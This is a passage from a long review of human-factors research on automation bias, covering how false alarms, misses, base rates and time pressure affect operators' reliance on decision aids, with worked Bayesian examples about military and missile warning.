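| Perfect | 40 correct alerts, 40 correct silences | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 correct alerts, 32 false alarms, 8 correct silences | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 correct alerts, 32 misses, 40 correct silences | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

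Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to act on a correct alert as those with a perfect aid, probably because they read the gauge first. Misses did not slow the response to alerts, but they drew attention away from the joystick. Average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone aid, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none.

The students followed 35% of false alarms but accepted only 5% of wrong silences. The two kinds of advice were equally trustworthy, since an alert from one aid and a silence from the other were each right 40 times out of 72. The design explains part of this apparently strong bias towards commission errors over omission errors. A failure that the aid missed stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds, so the student had many chances to notice it, whereas a student who pressed the key after a false alarm could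 not take the response back.

False alarms also caused harm that Meyer's distinction does not predict. The aid prone to them never missed a failure, so the students could have safely ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. Their tracking suffered even when the aid was silent, with an average error of 243. The miss-prone group's average was 182, but the difference could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons why tracking suffered. The constant alerts may have been disruptive, or the students may have been reading the gauge in advance to prepare for the next alert. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have given the students a low opinion of the aid as a whole.

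In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used eye-tracking to measure where 39 student pilots directed their attention as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for ten system failures. The faulty aids were again about 60% reliable, but each produced both false alarms and misses, with one kind of error three times as common as the other.

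| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first look at the gauges after an alert | 19 s (after the failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges during quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Failures detected while inspecting a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but were no better at detecting failures. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took almost as long to look after an alert as unaided pilots took to notice a failure. After looking, they spent about seven more seconds checking that the alert was genuine. In quiet periods all the pilots caught every failure, but in busy periods those with either faulty aid did worse than those with no aid. With about ten pilots in each group and only ten failures per pilot, the percentages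 are rough.

Delay after an alert from a false-alarm-prone aid is partly sensible, because a commander would want an operator to verify a doubtful alert before acting on it if there is time. The harm comes when the operator never checks, as happened with more than half of the failures while those pilots were busy.

False alarms appeared less harmful in other experiments. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, asked student pilots to steer while an aid that was about 75% reliable warned them of aircraft on a collision course. Per 80 aircraft, the aid made ten false alarms and ten misses in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and four misses in another. Pilots whose aid gave more false alarms were slower to act on alerts, as expected, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. Waiting may have helped, because a possible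 collision becomes easier to judge as the aircraft approach.

The two sets of results are compatible if the share of alerts that are false matters more than whether the aid tends towards false alarms or misses. In Dixon's experiment, 44% of the faulty aid's alerts were false, compared with only 28% in Wickens and Colcombe's. A moderate tilt towards false alarms may therefore be worth having, although real attacks are so rare that the share of false alerts in military warning can be far higher. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) weakly supports such a tilt. It found a marginal trend towards worse performance among professional air traffic controllers with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one.

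### The 2026 drone experiment

Earlier studies left open whether false alarms and misses change behaviour differently because of what they imply or because false alarms are more noticeable. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. The aid had four versions, according to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a talk by Yamani (2025), one of the researchers. One version was always right, and the other three were right 70% of the time, with errors either balanced or tilted towards false alarms or misses.

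Participants agreed with alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and agreed with the absence of an alert more often when it was prone to false alarms. The main pattern in the older experiments therefore does not depend on false alarms being louder or more annoying. Trust fell by similar amounts whichever error the aid made, and grew during the experiment only for people whose aid was perfect. This fits the suggestion that false alarms were especially harmful in Dixon's experiment because the students noticed them more.

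In the statistical analysis that Yamani describes, lower trust accounted for some of the effect of errors on agreement with alerts, but not for their effect on agreement with silence. A trust questionnaire might therefore help predict how a crew will treat an alarm but be of little use in predicting whether the crew watches the raw data when no alarm sounds. Yamani also calls the error rate of about 30% unrealistically high. Like the other experiments on false alarms and misses, this one shows how people treat an aid that fails often, not how many failures they would need to see before changing their habits with an aid that fails once a month.

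### How people learn an aid's reliability

All of these effects depend on what operators believe about the aid, and operators are slow to learn from experience how reliable it is. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 260 Australian students classified vessels on a sea chart. For each vessel, a student chose one of six types, saw an aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The student then learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next recommendation would be right.

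The aid's reliability changed without warning. In the first experiment it was 90% or 60% for 40 vessels and then 75% for the remaining 80. In the second it stayed at 75% for some students and alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels for others. In the third, the students read that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. Its reliability during the experiment was also 90%, except for 40 vessels when it fell to 70%, 50% or 30%.

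The students' average estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The most recent outcome had a large effect. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* reports a similar result from an experiment with a simulated agricultural vehicle, in which people rated the aid as less reliable and trusted it less when its errors were recent.

Strickland and colleagues compared several mathematical accounts of this learning. A simple one, the delta rule, moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome:

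new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The best-fitting model overall keeps two such estimates, one slow and one fast. A person relies on the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they use the fast one. For students who began with the 90% reliable aid, the average learning rates were 0.03 (slow) and 0.35 (fast), and the average threshold was 0.31. Starting from their average initial estimate of 78%, the model gives the following sequence.

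| Event | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Aid is wrong | 76% | 51% | 76% |
| Aid is wrong again | 73% | 33% | 33% |
| Aid is right | 74% | 56% | 74% |

On average, operators' trust in the aid barely changed after one error, fell sharply after a second in a row, and recovered after a single success. Individuals varied widely, and some reacted more sharply to single errors. Reacting strongly to consecutive errors is sensible if errors come in clusters, as they would when bad weather or jamming degrades a sensor. If errors occur at random, the operator becomes most sceptical just after an error, even though the aid is as accurate as before.

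Some students seemed not to learn at all. One account clearly fitted better than the rest for 83% of participants. Within this group, the best-fitting account for between 7% and 47% of people, depending on the condition, was a constant estimate of the aid's reliability. That share was highest when reliability fell from 90% to 70% and then recovered, so many people apparently took no notice of a drop that tripled the aid's error rate.

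The vessel task was also unusually good for learning, because students saw the right answer after every decision. An operator who accepts a label and moves on may never find out that it was wrong. A crew can therefore become too confident in its aid because it hasn't discovered all of the aid's errors.

### When overriding a more accurate aid pays

Suppose an operator judging tracks as hostile or friendly is right 75% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 tracks, on average, both are right on 67.5 and both are wrong on 2.5. They disagree on the other 30, where the aid is right on 22.5 and the operator on 7.5.

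An operator who never follows the aid gets 75% right, and one who always follows it gets 90%. An operator who overrides selectively does better than the aid only by picking the right disagreements:

team accuracy = 90% + 7.5% × (share of the aid's errors overridden) − 22.5% × (share of its correct advice overridden)

Both shares refer to the tracks on which the two disagree.

| What the operator does | Aid's errors overridden | Correct advice overridden | Team accuracy |
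|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the aid | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Overrides half of the disagreements at random | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Overrides with some skill | 50% | 30% | 87% |
| Always follows the aid | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Overrides with more skill | 50% | 10% | 91.5% |
| Overrides perfectly | 100% | 0% | 97.5% |

To be more accurate than the aid alone, the operator must override its errors at more than three times the rate at which they override its correct advice. This threshold is the ratio of the aid's odds of being right (9 to 1) to the operator's (3 to 1), and it rises to about 16 if the aid is right 98% of the time. An operator whose overrides improved on the weaker aid would then lower the team's accuracy by overriding the stronger one in the same way.

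Wickens and Colcombe, summarising earlier research, write that people working with an aid that is better than they are outperform people working alone, but do worse than if they had always followed the aid. When the aid's reliability falls below roughly 75%, people may keep depending on it even when they would do better to ignore it.

The calculation assumes that the software and the operator make errors independently and that every mistake is equally bad. Both assumptions can fail in military conditions. If the same jamming or ambiguous radar return misleads both the software and the operator, the operator will catch fewer of the software's errors, and the best possible accuracy falls below 97.5%. If shooting down an airliner is far worse than letting one hostile aircraft through, an operator may be right to override some "hostile" labels that are probably correct, even though this lowers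 the team's accuracy.

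## What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

Most of an aid's alarms can be false even if it almost never errs, when the event it is meant to detect is much rarer than its false alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions, though more common than missile attacks, are so uncommon that even a sensitive system with few false alarms would mostly warn drivers of crashes that were not coming.

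### From detection rate to predictive value

The predictive value of an alarm is the probability that a threat is real, given that the alarm has sounded. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an early-warning crew works eight-hour shifts judging whether sensor data show a real attack. The probability of an attack before any alarm, called the prior, is 1 in 100,000 for each shift. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 shifts without an attack, or about once in nine years.

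A million such shifts would contain 10 attacks and produce about 9.9 correct alarms. The other 999,990 shifts would produce about 100 false alarms. Only 9.9 of the 110 or so alarms would be real, so one alarm means about a 9% chance of attack. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers:

P(attack | alarm) = (p × H) / [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

Here p is the prior, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The rule is easier to use with odds:

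odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (H / F)

The likelihood ratio, H/F, measures how strongly an alarm points to an attack. In the example it is 9,900, so an alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1:99,999 to about 1:10.

A system that caught every attack would raise the predictive value of this crew's alarms only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 16.5%. The predictive value would reach 50% only if false alarms were about as rare as attacks. But Wickens and Colcombe point out that a low base rate leads to more false alarms if designers also want few misses.

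### A second sensor and a crisis

| Prior chance of attack | Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One alarm | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Alarms from two independent sensors | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Alarms from two sensors with a shared fault | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | One alarm | 99% |

An alarm from a second, equally good sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by another 9,900 if its errors are unrelated to the first sensor's. This is the argument for building warning systems around two kinds of sensor. The third row assumes a shared fault that makes the second sensor repeat half of the first's false alarms, so its alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.5, or about 2.

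The same arithmetic applies to the operator's agreement with the aid, which a commander may treat as a second opinion. If the operator confirms nearly all real attacks but also accepts half of the aid's false alarms, that agreement raises the probability of a real attack only from 9% to 16%.

In the last row, a grave crisis has raised the prior probability of attack to 1 in 100, and the same alarm from the same equipment now means a 99% chance of attack. If the crisis also made false alarms ten times as common, that chance would be 91%.

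Nobody can measure the prior probability of a nuclear attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, an analysis of warning systems for US nuclear forces, identifies this as a main difficulty, since there may be too little evidence for precise probabilities. The chance of attack after one alarm would be 1% with a prior of 1 in a million and 50% with a prior of 1 in 10,000. A crew that considered priors of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely should use the average of the three, which gives a 27% chance of attack after one alarm.

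### When to act

Whether a 9% chance of attack justifies a response depends on the response. Let R be the cost of responding when there is no attack, and M the cost of failing to respond when there is one. If the probability of attack is p, responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Responding is better when

p > R / (R + M)

The cost M includes only the harm that a response would have prevented. Retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight, so when the decision is whether to retaliate, M is less than the damage the attack does. The cost ratios below are also invented.

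| Response | R compared with M | Act if p exceeds | Cases in the previous table that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send people to shelters | 1 to 99 | 1% | All four |
| Fire at an aircraft that may be an airliner | 9 to 1 | 90% | Two independent sensors; one alarm in a crisis |
| Launch nuclear weapons | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | None (two independent sensors fall just short) |

Costs are much harder to set for real decisions. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies a similar rule to whether to act on a warning of war. It finds that the power-law curve for the severity of wars cannot serve as a probability distribution, because the area under it is infinite and its mean diverges.

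Under this rule, following an alarm is sound if the probability of attack, given everything the operator can find out in time, is above the threshold, and an error if it is below. Whether the attack later proves real makes no difference. A crew that reports an attack on a 99% probability and turns out to be wrong has made a commission error in the experimenters' sense, but may have reasoned well.

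An attentive operator can also defer too much because of a mistake in arithmetic. Base rate neglect means giving too little weight to how rare an event is. Von Felten and colleagues illustrate it with their breast-screening figures. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those flagged have it, yet physicians often give the 80% detection rate as the answer. A crew member who made this mistake would treat an alarm with a 9% chance of being real as if it had a 99% chance.

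### Is deference rational?

Many experiments count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, but a person who sensibly follows a good aid will also follow some of its errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition leads to contradictions. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the people follow it too little, yet the usual definition attributes most of the loss to following it too much.

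One proposal is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. By this standard, a person over-relies on the aid only if they follow it in more disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. Any remaining loss comes from following it in the wrong disagreements.

An invented example shows the difference. As before, the operator is right on 75% of radar tracks and the aid on 90%, and they disagree on 300 tracks in every 1,000. Suppose 60 of those 300 have visible signs of jamming, and the operator is right on 45 of them. The aid is right on 210 of the other 240.

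| Operator | Disagreements in which the operator follows the aid | Right judgements abandoned for wrong advice | Accuracy | Lost by following too often | Lost by choosing the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only when there is jamming (ideal) | 80% | 30 | 93% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows | 100% | 75 | 90% | 3 points | 0 |
| Overrides one disagreement in five at random | 80% | 60 | 87% | 0 | 6 points |

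The operator who always follows makes the most commission errors but is more accurate than the one who overrides at random. If the jamming left no visible sign, always following would be the best policy, and the 75 errors would not be evidence of automation bias.

This objection is strong against experiments in which participants had little to go on besides the advice, such as the drone task with its briefly flashed symbols. It is weaker against Skitka's monitoring experiment, where the students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate. About one instruction in 16 was wrong, so checking each one was worthwhile if making a mistake was more than about 16 times as bad as having to glance at the gauges. Perhaps it wasn't for the students, who had no real aircraft to lose. In missile warning, a mistake can be so harmful that checking is worthwhile even if the aid is wrong only once in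 many thousands of alerts, provided there is time.

Another test is to compare how often people check automation with how often an ideal operator would. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best pattern of checking was the same whatever the automation's reliability, contrary to the simple argument that a better aid needs less checking. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, it rated monitoring as less efficient among people with constant, highly reliable automation. At least some neglect of raw data therefore looks inefficient, though the paper expresses doubt that complacency explains poor monitoring well.

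### Searching for rare targets

People searching without an aid also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a finding by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000.

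A study supported by the US Army Research Laboratory used a task closer to guard duty. Participants watched simulated video from several security cameras for two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). They missed about 45% of the threats when two appeared and about 25% when 25 appeared. Many of the missed events were obvious, such as a person brandishing a knife.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared performance when targets appeared on 1–30% of trials with performance when they appeared on 40–60%. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, shifting their response criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professional radiologists and security officers shifted about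 as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

A higher criterion for rarer targets is partly what the rule for acting recommends. For an observer with sensitivity d′, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × R/M] / d′

If d′ is 3 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, this observer makes the fewest mistakes by missing about 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and about half of them at 1%. The 30% miss rate in Wolfe's experiment is therefore not proof of bad judgement. It becomes a serious problem when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence is the same as at 50%, and the observer should again miss only about 7%.

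Some misses happen because attention drifts, not because people want more evidence before reporting a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Telling an operator to report more readily would do little to prevent those misses. For moving displays, however, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect to the amount of evidence people require, and rejects the explanation that they stop searching too soon. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found that people also often missed rare road hazards when they saw a changing scene only briefly.

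Feedback after each trial increased the criterion shift in Caruso's analysis. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories can shift the other way and start placing doubtful cases in the rare category. An operator who learns after every alert that it was false is more like the participants who received feedback.

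That reluctance protects crews from acting on false alarms, but it is dangerous in a real attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that an enemy could exploit watch officers' belief that a surprise first strike is unlikely, for instance by encouraging them to mistake a nuclear explosion for a meteorite. An enemy could also cause false alarms to make crews reluctant to declare an emergency. In the example above, doubling the false-alarm rate would cut the predictive value from 9% to under 5%.

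### Frequent threats in the laboratory

Most experiments on automation bias present threats and wrong advice far more often than a warning crew would encounter them. In Dixon's gauge experiment a failure occurred on half of the trials, and the advisers in the aircraft and drone studies were wrong about half the time. If attacks were as common as the failures in Dixon's experiment, the invented warning system's alarms would be right 99.99% of the time and a crew should nearly always believe them. We can therefore learn little from these participants about how people treat an alarm that is right 9% of the time. Frequent errors also keep participants alert to the aid's failings, whereas a crew may see its system succeed many times before it errs.

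It is hard to make attacks as rare in an experiment as they are in reality. At one attack per 100,000 trials, an experiment would need two million trials to include 20 attacks. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reached that scale by analysing millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about searching luggage. It found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items, although they had little at stake.

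Researchers can instead describe the rarity to participants. Von Felten and colleagues told 46 British adults that colds are extremely common, influenza common and dengue fever very rare in Europe. Participants diagnosed 120 fictitious patients, judging each one before seeing an AI's advice, which was wrong half the time. They initially chose dengue less often than a cold. One of the two AI models had learned from data containing far too many dengue cases, and its advice roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue. As they worked with this model, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice on a patient. Yet when their first judgment was wrong, they accepted this model's correct advice only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the other, balanced model.

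People can therefore distrust an aid and still be influenced by how common it makes a threat seem. The evidence is limited because the patients came from an artificial data set with equal numbers of each disease, so participants could lose accuracy by acting on the stated rarity of a disease. If the effect holds for warning crews, an aid that reports too many attacks could raise the crew's own estimate of how common attacks are and lead them to give more weight to the next alarm.

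## What time pressure does to reliance on the aid

An operator who doubts an alarm needs time to check it against other evidence. A deadline can therefore change how much the operator relies on the aid even when the aid, the threat and the operator's trust stay the same. Some experiments have found more reliance under a deadline, some less, and some no change. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the deadline cuts short the time for looking at the raw data or the time for reading the advice and reconsidering.

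### Less time, less evidence

In a common psychological model, people make this kind of judgement by accumulating evidence. The operator looks at a track, notices a feature that points to a hostile or a friendly aircraft, looks again, and decides when the evidence is strong enough. In simple versions of the model, sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the time spent looking, so a quarter of the time gives half the sensitivity. The aid's label is just as informative when time is short, so the operator should give it more weight.

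In an invented example, half of the tracks are hostile and the aid labels 90% of all tracks correctly. An operator who optimally combines the label with their own evidence overrides the label only when that evidence favours the other answer by more than 9 to 1.

| Time to look | Operator's accuracy alone | Aid's errors overridden | Correct advice overridden | Accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
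| 80 seconds | 95% | 84% | 1% | 97% |
| 20 seconds | 79% | 30% | 2% | 92% |
| 5 seconds | 66% | 1% | 0.1% | 90% |

The operator with 5 seconds reasons perfectly and still follows 99% of the aid's errors, so a rise in commission errors under a deadline is not enough to show automation bias. People show automation bias if they stop looking before the deadline forces them to, or if they rely on the aid's label more than the loss of their own evidence justifies.

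Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured evidence gathering directly. Their 45 participants, all novices, searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They saw the whole image for a fifth of a second and then only a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much they uncovered. Some had 5 seconds per image and others had 10. On half of the trials, participants first saw the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time.

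People with 5 seconds moved the window faster than people with 10 seconds but uncovered less of the images that contained no weapon. Their accuracy was 83.7%, against 90.4% for the 10-second group, and their d′ was 2.0, against 2.8. The aid also made people stop searching sooner when there was no weapon. But it influenced both groups to about the same extent, so there was no sign that the shorter limit increased dependence on it.

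Rieger and colleagues suggest that their time limit was too mild, and their aid too mediocre, for the effect to appear. Even with 5 seconds, people were right about as often as the aid was. The aid's reliability does seem to matter. In Rieger and Manzey (2022), *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people again searched less when they had less time and when they had an aid, but a highly reliable aid removed the drop in performance caused by time pressure.

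An aid can shorten the search even when there is no deadline. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), online participants steered a ship on a simplified radar display to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. They could keep manoeuvring until they felt sure. With an aid that highlighted the most likely suspect, they answered sooner and more accurately, though still less accurately than they could have.

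### When a deadline improves decisions

Time pressure increased reliance most clearly in simulated drone missions. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), researchers varied how much time participants had to look for targets and how reliable their diagnostic aid was. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

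*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's advice and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the advice and matched or beat the aid. A deadline can help by stopping people from overriding a more accurate aid, because unskilled overrides lower the team's accuracy. However, the follow-up experiment found this benefit only when the target was hard to spot.

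This benefit would be unreliable in military warning. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the system is right on almost every shift, so pressure to go along with the system would do harm when an alarm sounds.

Time pressure also impaired performance in a more recent study with a different task, Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024). Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice. Those with 12 seconds per decision caught fewer of the aid's errors than those with 25.

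### Advice before or after a first judgement

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared showing people the AI's advice immediately with having them judge first, with and without timers. In the main experiment, 316 American adults spent 20 minutes online prescribing medicines to fictional aliens by applying a list of logical rules to each one's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants had a timer showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider in the judge-first version. The timer turned red when the time was up, but people could carry on.

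| Condition | Time per puzzle, without and with timers | Accuracy, without and with timers | Inferior or wrong advice followed, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 s, 44 s | 66%, 51% | — |
| Advice at once | 76 s, 41 s | 77%, 74% | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79 s, 55 s | 79%, 76% | 36%, 44% |

The timers made people follow bad advice much more often when they saw the advice immediately. The increase was smaller, and only marginal, when people had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. The accuracy figures give half credit for the inferior medicine, so some of this extra over-reliance reduced measured accuracy only a little.

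Relying on the aid may even have been sensible. At these speeds, timed participants who saw the advice at once could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, while those who answered before seeing it could treat about 22 and earn about 17. An air-defence crew facing dozens of incoming tracks is in a similar position, since every second spent on one track delays the others, but a crew judging a single missile alarm gains nothing from finishing early.

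In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people worked through alternating five-minute blocks with and without timers, and the increase in over-reliance was too small to distinguish from chance. One reason was that people who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers were removed. Crews that always train under time limits might also work quickly during an alarm when they have time to check, although nobody in this experiment was a trained operator.

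In the judge-first design, a deadline can shorten the time to study the case, the time to reconsider after the advice, or both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the two separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. People followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of shortening the time to study the case varied by task. The timers in the alien experiment limited both periods at once, so opposite effects may have partly cancelled out.

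Swaroop and colleagues offer an explanation that could cover both results. People tend to start from the first answer they meet and adjust away from it with effort. Time pressure makes them stop adjusting sooner, so they stay close to whichever came first, the aid's advice or their own judgement. Two luggage-screening experiments, with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image, also support having people judge before they see the advice. When the advice came first, the shorter limit lowered accuracy with or without an aid, but when it came after the person's own inspection, the shorter limit harmed only people who had no aid.

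Anchoring doesn't explain all the effects of time pressure. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people judged whether reviews were spam, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. Time pressure lowered both measures of appropriate reliance. People who were right at first were less likely to keep their answer when the advice was wrong, and those who were wrong at first were less likely to accept correct advice. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to greater reliance on the AI, but that alone would also have made people accept correct advice more often. Participants seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

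Other participants in the same study risked losing money. They spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy still fell.

### Military tasks and military participants

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, MIT, 2009) reports an experiment in which people could choose whether to use an aid. Sixteen participants, mostly students, had five minutes to match Tomahawk cruise missiles to a list of missions. They could do it by hand or press a button for a computer-generated plan, which always met the firm constraints but was usually not the best plan possible. In the high-pressure version, a message after three and a half minutes reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to replan.

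The odds of using the automation were twice as high in the high-pressure version (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4), and the quality of the plans did not detectably change. Boussemart and colleagues conclude that time pressure increased the use of the aid. But the new orders also made the old plan obsolete, and a planner with plenty of time might also have asked for a new one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of the changed orders.

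Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation after the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused to use an unfamiliar algorithm they knew was imperfect. The best result in the high-pressure version came from someone who accepted the computer's new plan and then improved one pair of assignments. Unlike an alarm, which interrupts operators whether they want it or not, an aid they must ask for can therefore go unused when it would help most.

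In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike, sometimes with AI advice. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong, and 60% where a military gain was set against harm to civilians or infrastructure. Scenario type was the only factor reported to affect these rates.

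This is weak evidence that deadlines leave reliance unchanged, because the analysis counts attacks, not how often people followed right or wrong advice. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had 4 seconds (70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100) than when they had 15 (73.3). The rating was 69.1 with AI advice and 75.2 without it. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance, but a person can feel less responsible for a decision without deferring more to the AI.

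Deadlines also cause stress, which might itself change how people treat advice. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested the effect of stress without a deadline on 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. Half went through a 15-minute procedure that combines social scrutiny with a loss of control, and the rest went through a harmless version. Measurements of the hormone cortisol and an anxiety questionnaire confirmed that the procedure caused stress.

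All participants then guessed which of three numbers came next in a sequence, saw an AI partner's answer and gave a final one. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, although participants were told that both were right about 90% of the time. When their first guess differed from the partner's answer, they switched to the better partner's answer more often, so they noticed the difference. Stress had no overall effect on reliance. Among the 63 men, those who were stressed and did not know that correct answers earned money relied less on the better partner than their unstressed counterparts did. This result comes from a small subgroup and is one of many comparisons, but it is weak evidence against the idea that stress makes people rely more on an aid. The extra reliance in the drone studies more likely came from the shortage of time than from stress.

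### Pathologists with a 10-second countdown

The most detailed evidence on professionals comes from the pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first unaided and later with an AI's prediction. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) published the first results in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Rosbach and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data, so their paper extends the 2024 study but does not replicate it.

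Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. Of the 38 cases in which an expert abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. These numbers are so small that, if the cases are independent, the countdown could have nearly doubled the frequency or nearly halved it.

The errors in the final estimates did become larger, averaging 19.4 percentage points in cases without a countdown and 27.8 in cases with one. Both papers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But individual errors varied so widely that chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in five, so the conclusion is tentative.

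The evidence is firmer that time pressure led the experts to give the AI more weight across all their estimates. The 2026 analysis treats each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 for the expert and 0.41 for the AI, and with it they were 0.50 and 0.48. A separate measure of reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is unlikely to be chance. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which covers the same experiment, reports that the experts' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

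Some of that reliance was useful. Under the countdown, the experts' average error grew from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the AI. With the AI, it grew only from 11.7 to 12.2 points, which could be due to chance.

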